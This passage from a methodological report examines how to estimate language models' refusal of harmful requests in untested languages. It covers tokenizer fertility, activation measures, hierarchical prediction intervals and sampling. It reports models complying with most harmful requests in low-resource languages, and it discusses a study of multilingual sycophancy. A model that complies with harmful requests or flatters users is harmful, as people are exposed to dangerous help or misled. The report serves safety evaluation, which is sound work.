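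### Internal measurements in place of behavioural tests

On present evidence, AUC computed from a model's activations can't replace people who judge its answers in Khmer or Twi. AUC was high in most of the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, whether the model refused nearly all harmful requests or very few.

Signal strength is a more promising measure, but it doesn't translate simply into a refusal rate. In Oppong and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5, the retained component was about −1% in both Swahili and Amharic. In Aziz and colleagues' test, a Qwen2.5 model refused 22.9% of harmful requests in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic. The requests differed, so the comparison is rough. Before using signal strength as a substitute, researchers would have to show that it predicts refusal rates in languages left out of the analysis, which neither study attempted.

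A low AUC would still be a useful warning, because a model that doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests has little basis for refusing selectively. A high AUC doesn't establish whether the model will refuse harmful requests. Internal measurements can also help a developer choose a fix once a behavioural test has found a problem. Outside testers usually can't take these measurements on commercial models, and all the measurements of refusal signals described here come from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

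They also save less work than they seem to, because someone still has to write harmful and harmless requests in the language or translate them into it. A team with 32 harmful requests in Twi could instead send them to the model and ask a Twi speaker to read the 32 answers. The resulting refusal rate would have a margin of error of up to about 17 percentage points, which is crude but enough to distinguish a model that refuses 90% of the time from one that refuses 5%.

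## Predicting safety from capability and tokenizer measures

Testing refusal, or measuring the activations behind it, requires harmful requests in each language. Researchers can measure how much text a language has online, how a tokenizer splits its words and how well a model translates it without such requests. If one of these measures predicted refusal well, testers could use existing figures to estimate the compliance rate in an untested language.

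### The candidate proxies

Pretraining data size is the amount of text in a language that the model learned from. Researchers usually take its logarithm, because English has so much more text than most languages. On a base-10 scale, a language with ten billion words scores 10 and one with ten million scores 7. Researchers often have to use a language's share of Common Crawl in place of the true amount.

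A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads. Its vocabulary comes from strings that are frequent in a sample of text, so a language with little text in that sample gets few long tokens of its own. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

$$\text{fertility} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{words}}, \qquad \text{token ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the language}}{\text{tokens in English for the same text}}$$

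"This is our responsibility" is *Tse nasha vidpovidalnist* in Ukrainian, written here in Latin letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, reports that Llama 3.3's tokenizer splits the last word into four tokens (vid-povid-al-nist) and Qwen3's splits it into nine. Suppose the other two Ukrainian words and all four English words are single tokens.

| Sentence and tokenizer | Words | Tokens | Fertility | Token ratio to English |
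|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, either tokenizer | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ukrainian, Llama 3.3 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ukrainian, Qwen3 | 3 | 11 | 3.7 | 2.75 |

Fertility rises more than the token ratio because Ukrainian needs fewer words to say the same thing. The token ratio is also more reliable for languages such as Khmer, Lao and Thai, which don't normally put spaces between words. A program that counts words by spaces treats a whole Khmer phrase as one word and calculates a very high fertility.

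Ovcharov measured fertility on parallel news text with six tokenizers. The average was 1.23 in English, 1.46 in Spanish, 2.25 in Polish, 2.66 in Ukrainian and 3.09 in Greek. Fertility in Greek ranged from 2.29 with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer to 5.73 with Qwen3's, so a tester has to calculate it separately for each tokenizer. This takes little compute because it doesn't involve running the model.

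Capability measures require running the model. One is its accuracy at matching sentences to their translations, which predicted how far training to reduce toxicity carried over to other languages in Li and colleagues' experiment. Testers can also score the model's translations against human ones, or use its scores on exam questions in the language.

Researchers can calculate typological distance from English, or from whichever language the safety training used, without the tokenizer or the model. Some also include shared ancestry and geographic distance.

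### How performance prediction works

Researchers have used such measures for several years to predict accuracy on ordinary language tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues, 2021) studied two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, which cover about 100 languages each. Developers adapt these models to a task using examples in one language, then use the models for the same task in other languages.

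The researchers described each test language with four features: its pretraining data size, how well its grammatical traits were represented in the pretraining data, the overlap between its tokens and those of the language used for adaptation, and the grammatical distance between the two languages. They then fitted a regression model to predict a score from these features. The model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

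To imitate an untested language, they held out each language in turn, as Zhang and colleagues did with safety results, predicted its score, and averaged the errors. Their baseline prediction was the average of the remaining results. The table gives the errors for XLM-R in percentage points.

| Task | Plain average | Predictor, language held out | Predictor, some results in the language known |
|---|---|---|---|
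| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 11.6 | 11.5 | 8.3 |
| Finding names in text | 12.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 |

For new languages, the predictor was hardly better than using the average. For mBERT, it was worse on names: its error was 15.5 points, compared with 13.7 for the average. It did much better when it was given other results in the same language.

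In a second experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues tested how well the predictor ranked languages. Given pairs of languages with one held out, it picked the higher-scoring one at least 95% of the time. From a predictor like this, readers could learn that a model will probably do worse in Lao than in Thai without learning whether its score in Lao will be 40% or 70%.

A more direct alternative is to machine-translate a test set into the new language and run it. Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, compared this with two predictors on four tasks. On the sentence-inference task, the translated test missed the true score by 2.7 points on average, while the predictors missed by 3.4 and 3.9. On TyDiQA-GoldP, whose questions people had written separately in each language, the translated test missed by 7.8 points, no better than the plain average, while the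 predictors missed by about 5. Most multilingual safety tests consist of translated English requests, so they may be similarly weak substitutes for what people would actually write.

A harder test is to hold out a whole tier of languages. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models*, fitted predictors to languages in Joshi and colleagues' classes 4 and 5, then predicted scores for languages in class 3 and below. For XLM-R, the predictors that used results from only one task did worse than simply predicting the average score.

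Predictors that learned from 11 tasks together did better, and the best of them had about 18% less error than the best single-task predictor. However, the lower-class languages were missing only from the task being predicted. For example, when the predictor estimated how well XLM-R would answer questions in Swahili, it could use the model's Swahili results on other tasks.

Newer work has refined these methods, but the difficulty remains. Ng and colleagues used 100 to 700 typological features instead of the full 800 and supplied the resulting distances between languages to ProxyLM, a system that predicts how well models translate. ProxyLM's error fell by only 0.2% to 1.4%.

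### Whether the same proxies predict refusal

The 11 tasks all measured language ability, and a model that labels Swahili nouns badly will probably answer Swahili questions badly too. Refusal also depends on safety training, which a developer can change without changing the tokenizer, the pretraining text or the language's grammar. In Slovenian, for example, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses 33.7% of the time, while the version that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained in English did so 2.1% of the time. A rule based only on those three features would have predicted the same rate for both models.

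Capability in a language can affect safety in two opposite ways. A model that understands a language better may refuse more harmful requests in it, but its answers to the requests it doesn't refuse will be more useful. Suppose a model fails to refuse 90% of harmful requests in a language it barely knows, and 20% of those replies contain usable help, so that it gives harmful answers to 18% of the requests. In a language it knows moderately well, the figures might be 60% and 70%, which gives 42%. In one it knows well, they might be 10% and 100%, which gives 10%. The risk in this example is greatest at moderate capability, so a straight line fitted to capability would miss the peak.

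Models also aren't always safer in the languages they handle better. More than a third of the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested were least safe in English, presumably the language they handle best.

Published figures for seven languages cover both fertility, from Ovcharov's measurements, and compliance, from Wang and colleagues' refusal test: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, German and Polish. Ranking these languages by average fertility gives almost the same order as ranking them by Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is an identical order. The correlation is 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.18 for Gemma-2-9B.

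With seven languages, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be chance, so only Llama's result is good evidence of a link. Gemma complied with less than 3% of the requests in every language, so there was little variation for any proxy to predict. The check also uses average fertility across six tokenizers instead of the fertility of each model's own tokenizer. Even so, a tester who had seen only Llama's results would have trusted fertility far too much as a guide to the other two models.

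### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* covers six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters and proposes that tokenizer fertility helps explain why safety weakens in some languages.

The researchers gave each model a user's opinion and two fixed replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. The models didn't write replies of their own. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each fixed reply, averaged per token, and counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply was more probable. They ran 188,100 of these comparisons on each model, covering 33 topics, four of which were safety-critical.

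The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply. The "zero-shot" languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual instruction-tuning data.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 zero-shot languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
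| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The rate of agreement clearly rises in the zero-shot languages, but the reason is less clear. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time if nothing else favoured either reply. Several of the highest rates are close to 50%, so they may reflect a loss of any preference rather than a stronger preference for agreeing. The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was also about the same for neutral and safety-critical topics (29.0 and 28.8 points for Mistral), as we would expect from a general loss of understanding.

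Some models favoured the agreeing reply for more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so guessing alone doesn't explain the worst results. But the published examples of agreeing replies all begin with "Yes", and a model could favour those replies because the opening is familiar, regardless of what follows it.

The researchers also tested whether adding language family and script to tier improves the predictions. Tier alone accounted for 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model, and the three together accounted for 61% to 91%. Some of that improvement is automatic. The 38 languages use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts appear in only one language in the set. A regression with a separate term for each script can match the rates in those 13 languages exactly, even if script has no effect. It also has no term for a script outside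 the set, and the researchers didn't test it on held-out languages.

They go further and describe fertility as a mediator, meaning a step in a causal chain. On this account, when a language has little text, the tokenizer splits its words into many fragments, which makes the meaning of a request less clear to the model, and the model then fails to disagree or refuse as it was trained to.

Tokenizer fertility and sycophancy had a strong positive correlation across languages in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but not in Gemma 3 or Sarvam-M. The researchers attribute the exceptions to tokenizers designed to handle Indian scripts efficiently, and call the pattern causal evidence. But they also report that the two models had training aimed at some of the languages written in those scripts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data.

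To test mediation, researchers would have to compare languages with equal amounts of text but different fertility, or train models that differ only in their tokenizers. They would also need a better measure of fertility, because the study counts words by the spaces between them, which inflates the figures for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of its five zero-shot languages.

### When the link with fertility reversed

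In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models with the same architecture on the same text in 31 languages, varying only the tokenizer. The study measured how well the models predicted text, not how safe they were. The main analysis uses 29 tokenizers, each with its own model of 1.27 billion parameters.

Meister scored the models in bits per byte, the amount of information a model needs to encode each byte of a text. A lower score means better prediction. In the 31 trained languages, models predicted slightly worse when their tokenizer had higher fertility, scoring about 0.018 bits per byte higher for each standard deviation of fertility within a given language.

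The relationship reversed when Meister averaged the scores over 215 languages, 184 of which were missing from the training text. The correlation between a tokenizer's fertility and its model's score was −0.57, so models whose tokenizers split words into more pieces tended to predict text better.

The figure of 0.018 comes from comparing tokenizers within each language, while the correlation of −0.57 comes from comparing overall averages. When Meister used overall averages for the trained languages as well, the correlation was 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero. So on a like-for-like comparison, the correlation changed from roughly zero to negative. When fertility was calculated on a different collection of text, the negative correlation shrank to −0.37 and was no longer statistically significant.

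Meister's explanation is that a tokenizer specialized in the trained languages breaks unfamiliar text into single bytes or very short strings, so the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. A tokenizer with a broader vocabulary finds longer tokens in the same text, and the model treats them as it would in the trained languages they resemble. It then makes confident predictions that are often wrong, which the score penalizes heavily.

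A safety tester has a different problem, because the tokenizer is fixed and the languages vary. *TokEval* shows that a proxy can relate differently to a model's behaviour in languages the model was trained on than in languages it never saw, and the untested languages include many that it never saw. The paper doesn't show that high fertility makes refusal better or worse in any language.

### What else can go wrong

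The proxies overlap so much that a regression can't easily separate their effects. Ukrainian and Polish have similar numbers of speakers, but CulturaX, a large collection of pretraining text, has 3.1 times as much Polish. Ovcharov argues that this shortage helps explain why Ukrainian has 18% higher fertility. Less text probably also means worse translation and lower exam scores. If all four measures change together, a rule can predict well even if it puts the most weight on the wrong one.

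The mistake matters when fertility, the average number of tokens per word, changes but the amount of training text doesn't. Ovcharov cites work in which developers cut fertility by 15% to 30% in poorly served languages by giving them more of the tokenizer's vocabulary. If fertility predicted refusal only because it reflected the amount of text, the new tokenizer would improve the predicted refusal rate but not the real one.

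The features that seem important also vary between models and tasks. In Srinivasan and colleagues' predictor for XLM-R, data size accounted for 92% of the total feature importance for sentence inference but 27% for part-of-speech tagging. In the 11-task study by Ahuja and colleagues, the predictor for mBERT relied on fertility, while the one for XLM-R instead used the share of words that the tokenizer splits.

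A rule fitted on one model can mislead testers about the next. In Aziz and colleagues' results, Qwen's average refusal rate for the low tier was 28.8%, and a rule that matched it would have been more than 40 points too low for Gemma. Meister had a similar problem when predicting the scores of models that used either of two tokenizers from outside the experiment. Six of the eight actual scores fell within the 90% prediction intervals, but on one measure the model with Llama 3's tokenizer ranked 21st of 40 after the predictor had ranked it first.

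The proxies aren't available for many untested languages. FLORES+, the collection of parallel texts that Meister used, covers 215 languages, about 3% of the world's total, and most languages have no measured share of Common Crawl. For thousands of untested languages, a tester would have only geographical information and an incomplete record of the grammar. Ahuja and colleagues found geographical distance the most useful measure of relatedness in their study, and suggest that this may be partly because it has no missing values.

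### Validating a proxy

To support a claim about safety, a proxy has to predict measured refusal rates, not just accuracy on other tasks. The tester needs results for harmful and harmless requests in enough languages to fit a rule and check it. Ivanova's five languages ranked in the same order as their resource classes, but five results can't show how much of the difference was due to text, script or language family. The tester should also choose the proxy and the form of the rule before seeing the results used to check it, because with enough proxies, one will fit by chance.

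The languages held out should differ from the rest in the same way as the languages the claim is about.

| Held out of the fitting | Claim that a good result would support |
|---|---|
| One language at a time | The rule works for another language of a kind already tested |
| A whole family or script | The rule works for a language with no tested relative, or in a new script |
| The lowest tier | The rule works for languages with less text than those used to fit it |
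| A whole model | The rule works for a model with few or no safety results of its own |

Holding out one language at a time is the easiest of these tests to pass. Most multilingual test sets consist largely of Indo-European languages, so a predictor can usually learn about the held-out language from a related one, such as Dutch from German.

Aziz and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to predict a whole tier. A tester with results for only the high and medium tiers might assume that refusal falls by the same amount from medium to low as it does from high to medium.

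| Model | High tier | Medium tier | Predicted low tier | Actual low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 63.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 56.1% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 70.3% |

The prediction is too optimistic by 20 to 34 points for all three models. It would also have hidden that Qwen and Llama failed to refuse most harmful requests in the low tier. A curve might have fitted better, but two tiers are too few to tell which curve to use.

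The rule also has to be more accurate than simple guesses, such as the average of the tested languages or of the nearest tier. Testers should publish its errors for each tier, because an overall average can hide the failures that matter most. Guessing Llama's compliance rate in each of Wang and colleagues' 14 languages from the average of the other 13 gives a typical error of 15 points. In Yoruba, the guess is 8.5%, but the actual rate is 82.9%.

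Underestimating compliance with harmful requests is worse than overestimating it. A rule that predicts 5% compliance where the true rate is 30% leaves people exposed to harm, while the reverse error wastes a tester's time. Testers should therefore report how many of the languages in which refusal collapsed each proxy would have labelled safe.

Capability scores from the held-out languages can stay in the data if the tester will also have them for the languages the claim is about. Safety results from the held-out languages have to come out, along with results from any close variety listed under another name. Even a proxy that passes all these checks is supported only down to the lowest tier in which someone has measured refusal, so a rule that works for Yoruba and Khmer is still untested for a language with no written text online.

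## Statistical inference to an untested language

Without a reliable proxy, a tester can still treat the tested languages as a sample and calculate how far an untested one is likely to differ from them. The calculation has to allow for uncertainty about both the model's refusal rate in each tested language and how much that rate varies between languages. The first is greater when the tester has made few requests in a language, and the second when the tester has results in few languages. More requests in Yoruba would therefore give a more precise rate for Yoruba but wouldn't show what rate to expect in an untested language such as Hausa.

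### Few prompts in one language

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and on machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small safety classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

In Yoruba, 6 of the 25 requests (24%) in HarmBench's "contextual" subset got an unsafe response, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 43.4%. In English, none of the same 25 requests did, but the interval still reaches 13.3%. Narrowing the Yoruba interval to about five points either way would take roughly 280 requests. Gaikwad therefore warns against relying on any single percentage.

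The interval allows only for chance in which requests and responses ended up in the test, not for errors in translation or labelling, which may be much larger. Gaikwad's classifier labelled 9.3% of the Yoruba responses to all 75 requests unsafe. In Aziz and colleagues' test, the model that gave those responses failed to refuse 79.2% of harmful requests in Yoruba. The two tests used different requests, and many non-refusals may have been harmless or garbled, but the classifier may also have missed harmful answers, since no Yoruba speaker checked its labels.

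### The same prompts in five languages

Because the separate results are so uncertain, Gaikwad pools them for the main comparison. The five other languages together had 35 unsafe responses out of 375 (9.3%), while English had none out of 75. If every response had been equally likely to be unsafe, the chance of all 35 falling outside English would be 0.13%.

That calculation treats the 375 responses as independent, but they come from only 75 requests, each used five times. A request that gets an unsafe response in Hindi may be more likely to get one in Bengali. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this kind of dependence using MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62, so the 2,500 answers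 were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

If all 375 responses were independent, the interval for Gaikwad's pooled rate of 9.3% would be 6.8% to 12.7%. If each request always had the same result in all five languages, there would be only 75 independent observations, and the interval would be 4.6% to 18.0%. The correct width is probably somewhere between these two.

This objection does not apply to the comparison with English, because the English test used the same 75 requests. Suppose language made no difference, so that each unsafe response to a request was as likely to occur in English as in any of the other five languages. The chance that none of the 35 unsafe responses would be in English is then at most $(5/6)^{35}$, or about 0.17%, however they are spread over the requests. Gaikwad's result is therefore good evidence that, by this classifier's labels, Llama was less safe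 in these five languages taken together than in English.

Finding that English is the safest of six tested languages is much weaker evidence about how English compares with other languages in general. If refusal varied between languages for unknown reasons, English would have a one-in-six chance of coming out safest, and testing more requests would not change that chance.

The results also can't show how much the five languages differ. Each language had between 5 and 8 unsafe responses, a smaller spread than chance would usually produce even if all five had the same true rate.

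### A model with two levels

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine trials of a drug. The drug may work better in some groups of patients than in others, and doctors want to know how well it will work in a group nobody has studied. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argue in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* that the average effect is an incomplete answer and that researchers should also predict the effect in a new study.

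Their approach carries over to languages. Let $R_l$ be the true refusal rate for harmful requests in language $l$, which belongs to stratum $h$, and let $\hat R_l$ be the rate measured with $m$ requests:

$$R_l = \mu_h + u_l, \qquad u_l \sim N(0,\,S_h^2)$$

$$\hat R_l = R_l + e_l, \qquad e_l \sim N\!\left(0,\ \frac{R_l(1-R_l)}{m}\right)$$

The stratum has an average rate $\mu_h$. The language effect $u_l$ is how far this language's rate is from that average, and $S_h$ is the typical size of such differences. The error $e_l$ comes from testing a limited number of requests, so it shrinks as $m$ grows, but $u_l$ doesn't. The model is hierarchical because requests are grouped within languages and languages within strata.

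With $k$ tested languages and an estimated average $\hat\mu_h$, the model gives two intervals:

$$\text{confidence interval for the average:}\quad \hat\mu_h \pm t\cdot\text{SE}$$

$$\text{prediction interval for one new language:}\quad \hat\mu_h \pm t\,\sqrt{\hat S_h^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier $t$ comes from a t distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom and is larger when there are few languages. As the number of languages grows, SE approaches zero and the confidence interval narrows toward a single number, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the real variation between languages.

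A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, reanalysed seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug lowered a depression score by 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The widest prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.94 points worse.

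### Predicting the low tier from the high tier

Aziz and colleagues published refusal rates for each of their 23 languages, so we can treat the ten high-tier languages as the only ones tested and check how well the model predicts the rates for the six low-tier languages.

Gemma's ten measured rates average 94.5%, with a standard error of 0.7 points and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Removing the variation expected from testing only 572 requests per language leaves about 2.0 points of real variation between languages. With ten languages, $t$ is 2.31, so the confidence interval is $94.5 \pm 1.6$ and the prediction interval is $94.5 \pm 4.9$.

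| Model | Average of ten high-tier languages | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new language | Actual rates in six low-tier languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 84–88% | 80–91% | 4–44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 93–96% | 90–99% | 55–86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 76–91% | 59–100% | 10–45% |

None of the 18 low-tier results falls inside its 95% prediction interval, although about 17 should. Gemma in Swahili comes closest, at 86.2%. All 18 still fall outside when the model is fitted to log-odds, so the normal distribution doesn't explain the misses. Using log-odds keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and moves the lower limits by about three points or less.

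The medium tier fares better, with 14 of its 21 results inside the intervals. Qwen accounts for five of the seven misses.

Llama's interval is the widest mainly because it refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese. Without Japanese, the interval would have been 76% to 96%, and the Japanese rate would have fallen 19 points below its lower end. A prediction interval can reflect only the variation among the tested languages.

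### Exchangeability

These predictions failed because they assumed that the low-tier languages were exchangeable with the high-tier ones. Higgins and colleagues define exchangeability as a judgement made before seeing the results. The true rates may differ, but nobody has grounds for expecting one to be higher than another. In symbols, the joint probability of the rates is the same for any reordering $\pi$ of the languages:

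$$p(R_1,\dots,R_k) = p(R_{\pi(1)},\dots,R_{\pi(k)})$$

Estimating refusal rates in untested languages from the rates in tested ones assumes that nothing known beforehand gave a reason to expect different rates in the two groups. If the tested languages were drawn at random from a list, this assumption holds for the languages on that list. Without a random draw, the tester has to defend the assumption as a judgement. For example, Khmer has far less text online than German, and refusal tends to be weaker in languages with little text, so a tester who knew both facts had reason to expect a lower refusal rate in Khmer.

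The results also contradict exchangeability. In all three models, every low-tier language had a lower refusal rate than every high-tier language. If the 16 languages were exchangeable, the chance of the six low-tier languages having the six lowest rates would be one in 8,008 for each model. English probably shouldn't be treated as exchangeable with the other nine high-tier languages either, because it had the highest refusal rate in all three models.

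Higgins and colleagues suggest assuming partial exchangeability when a known factor matters. Here, that would mean treating languages as exchangeable within a tier but not between tiers, which is why the model gives each tier its own average and standard deviation.

Hand-picked samples can violate even partial exchangeability, because the languages that are practical to test are probably the better-served ones within each tier. Being untested is then evidence that a language is less well served than others in its tier. One way to check a sample is to ask whether someone who saw the full list of languages, but no results, could guess which ones were tested. If they could, using features that could also affect refusal, the tested languages are a poor basis for predicting the rest.

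Standard statistical tools don't detect when test data fail to represent the conditions of use. HiBayES, which fits hierarchical models to evaluation results, and Miller's standard errors both assume that the data are representative. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neither explicitly models the conditions of use.

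If languages are exchangeable, a tester does not need to assume a normal distribution. Among $n$ tested languages and one new one, each is equally likely to have the lowest rate, so the new language has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of having a lower rate than all the tested ones. With 19 tested languages, the lowest measured rate is a 95% lower limit for the next language. A 95% range from the lowest measured rate to the highest requires 39 tested languages. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) develops more general methods of this kind and notes that some of them need a minimum number of groups to give an informative range.

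Thousands of requests in a few languages are no substitute for testing more languages, because responses in the same language tend to resemble each other. For data grouped like this, *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses a hierarchical form of exchangeability, in which whole groups are exchangeable with each other and so are the observations within a group. Aziz and colleagues sent 5,720 harmful requests in ten high-tier languages, but these provide only ten examples of how responses can differ from one language to another.

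### Predicting from within the low tier

Using the six low-tier languages to predict a seventh gives very different intervals.

| Model | Average of six low-tier languages | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a seventh language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 13–45% | 0–71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% | 59–82% | 40–100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 17–48% | 0–74% |

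To check these intervals, we can leave out each low-tier language in turn and predict it from the other five. All 18 results fall inside their intervals, though Qwen's 4.4% in Amharic is inside by only a tenth of a percentage point. With log-odds, all but two fall inside, the exceptions being Amharic in Qwen and in Llama. The check is less thorough than it looks because the 18 results cover only six languages.

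The intervals reflect the uncertainty but are too wide to be very useful. Gemma refused more than half of the harmful requests in each of the six tested languages, yet the interval for a seventh includes a refusal rate of 40%, which would be a collapse. Under the fitted model, the chance of a collapse in the next language is about 7%.

Testing ten times as many requests in each of the same six languages would lower the standard error of Gemma's average only from 4.23 points to 4.17. Adding six more languages, with 572 requests each and as much variation between them as between the first six, would lower it to about 3.0. Once a team has enough requests to measure each language roughly, adding languages is therefore a better use of further testing than adding requests.

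Prediction intervals are also unreliable when they rest on so few groups. Mátrai and colleagues simulated thousands of meta-analyses and calculated how much of the true distribution each 95% interval covered. In a case with seven studies and large differences between them, intervals from Higgins and colleagues' formula covered somewhere between 80% and 90% on average. Half of the intervals covered 98% or more, but a minority covered far too little, and a tester can't tell from a single interval which kind it is. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the formula's use of $k-2$ degrees of freedom as an ad hoc adjustment.

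The formula can give intervals that are far too narrow when its estimate of the variation between groups is zero. In one simulation with small differences between studies, this happened often enough that even with 30 studies, many intervals covered only about 40% of the true effects. The results for Gaikwad's five languages vary less than expected by chance, so the formula would estimate no variation between languages, and its prediction for a sixth language would be far too precise.

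A few requests in the new language narrow the range much more than further work on the other languages. Suppose a tester sends Gemma 25 harmful requests in a seventh low-tier language and it refuses 13 of them, or 52%. On their own, those responses give an interval of about 33% to 70%. The hierarchical model combines them with the tier's average:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat R_l + \lambda\,\hat\mu_h, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{sampling variance}}{\text{sampling variance}+\hat S_h^2}$$

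With 25 requests, the sampling variance is almost equal to the variance between languages, so $\lambda$ is 0.49. The estimate is 61%, about halfway between the test result of 52% and the tier's average of 70.3%. Its range is roughly 47% to 75%, compared with 40% to 100% before the test. The new range is slightly too narrow because its calculation assumes the tier's average and standard deviation are known.

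Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies it to the items in an evaluation to help decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops a method for handling a group with a few observations without relying on a normal distribution.

Partial pooling can also mislead if the new language is unlike the rest of its tier. The tier's average then pulls the estimate in the wrong direction, and the pull is strongest when the tester has sent the fewest requests.

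### When no tested language collapses

A developer may want to report something simpler, such as that refusal didn't collapse in any of the languages tested. Suppose refusal collapses in a share $q$ of all the languages on a list, and a tester draws $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding no collapse is about $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

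$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Languages tested, none with a collapse | With 95% confidence, the share with a collapse is below |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Finding no collapse in ten tested languages is thus compatible with a collapse in a quarter of the languages on the list. Most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, so even if those languages were chosen at random and a model passed in all of them, it could still fail in many others.

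The calculation holds only if the tested languages are drawn at random. The invented list in the discussion of sampling has 150 languages, with 20 in the high tier, 30 in the medium tier and 100 in the low tier. Suppose refusal collapses in 50 of the low-tier languages, a third of the whole list, and in no others. A random draw of ten languages would have less than a 2% chance of including none of those 50. A team that chose its ten from the high and medium tiers would be certain to include none of them, and the formula would still give 26%.

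In Aziz and colleagues' results, Qwen and Llama both collapsed in all six low-tier languages but in none of the 17 high- and medium-tier languages, though Llama came close in Korean, with a refusal rate of 50.5%. A tester who tried only those 17 languages and applied the formula would conclude that each model collapsed in fewer than 16% of languages.

In a stratified sample, the tester should apply the formula to each stratum separately. The 20-language design described earlier had 12 languages in the low tier. If none of the 12 had a collapse, the share of low-tier languages with a collapse could still be as high as 22%.

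The formula also assumes that the tester would recognise a collapse. With only 14 requests per language, as in Faruna's test, a model that really complies with 60% of harmful requests would comply with seven or fewer about 31% of the time, and the tester would record no collapse.

### Why related languages count for less

Drawing languages at random addresses how they are chosen, but a hand-picked set may also contain close relatives that behave alike. In 1889, Francis Galton pointed out that societies share customs because they have a common history or have borrowed from each other. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) recounts that anthropologists still call the resulting lack of independence Galton's problem. Linguists face the same problem with close relatives such as Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. *Computational Typology* (2025) adds that neighbouring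 languages can acquire the same feature through contact, even if they are unrelated.

Allowing for ancestry and geography can greatly change a study's conclusions about languages. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* tested 191 proposed universals of grammar and found support for 174 when it treated languages as independent, but for only 89 when it allowed for both factors.

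For a sample in equal groups, the design effect measures how much information the grouping costs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (g-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective number of languages} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here $g$ is the number of languages in each group, and $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. The correlation is 0 if related languages are no more alike than unrelated ones and 1 if they always have the same result. With 20 languages in four groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$, so the 20 languages give about as much information as 7 unrelated ones.

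| Correlation within groups | 20 languages count as | Approximate limit on the share with a collapse, if none has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

The last column is approximate because the design effect strictly applies to averages.

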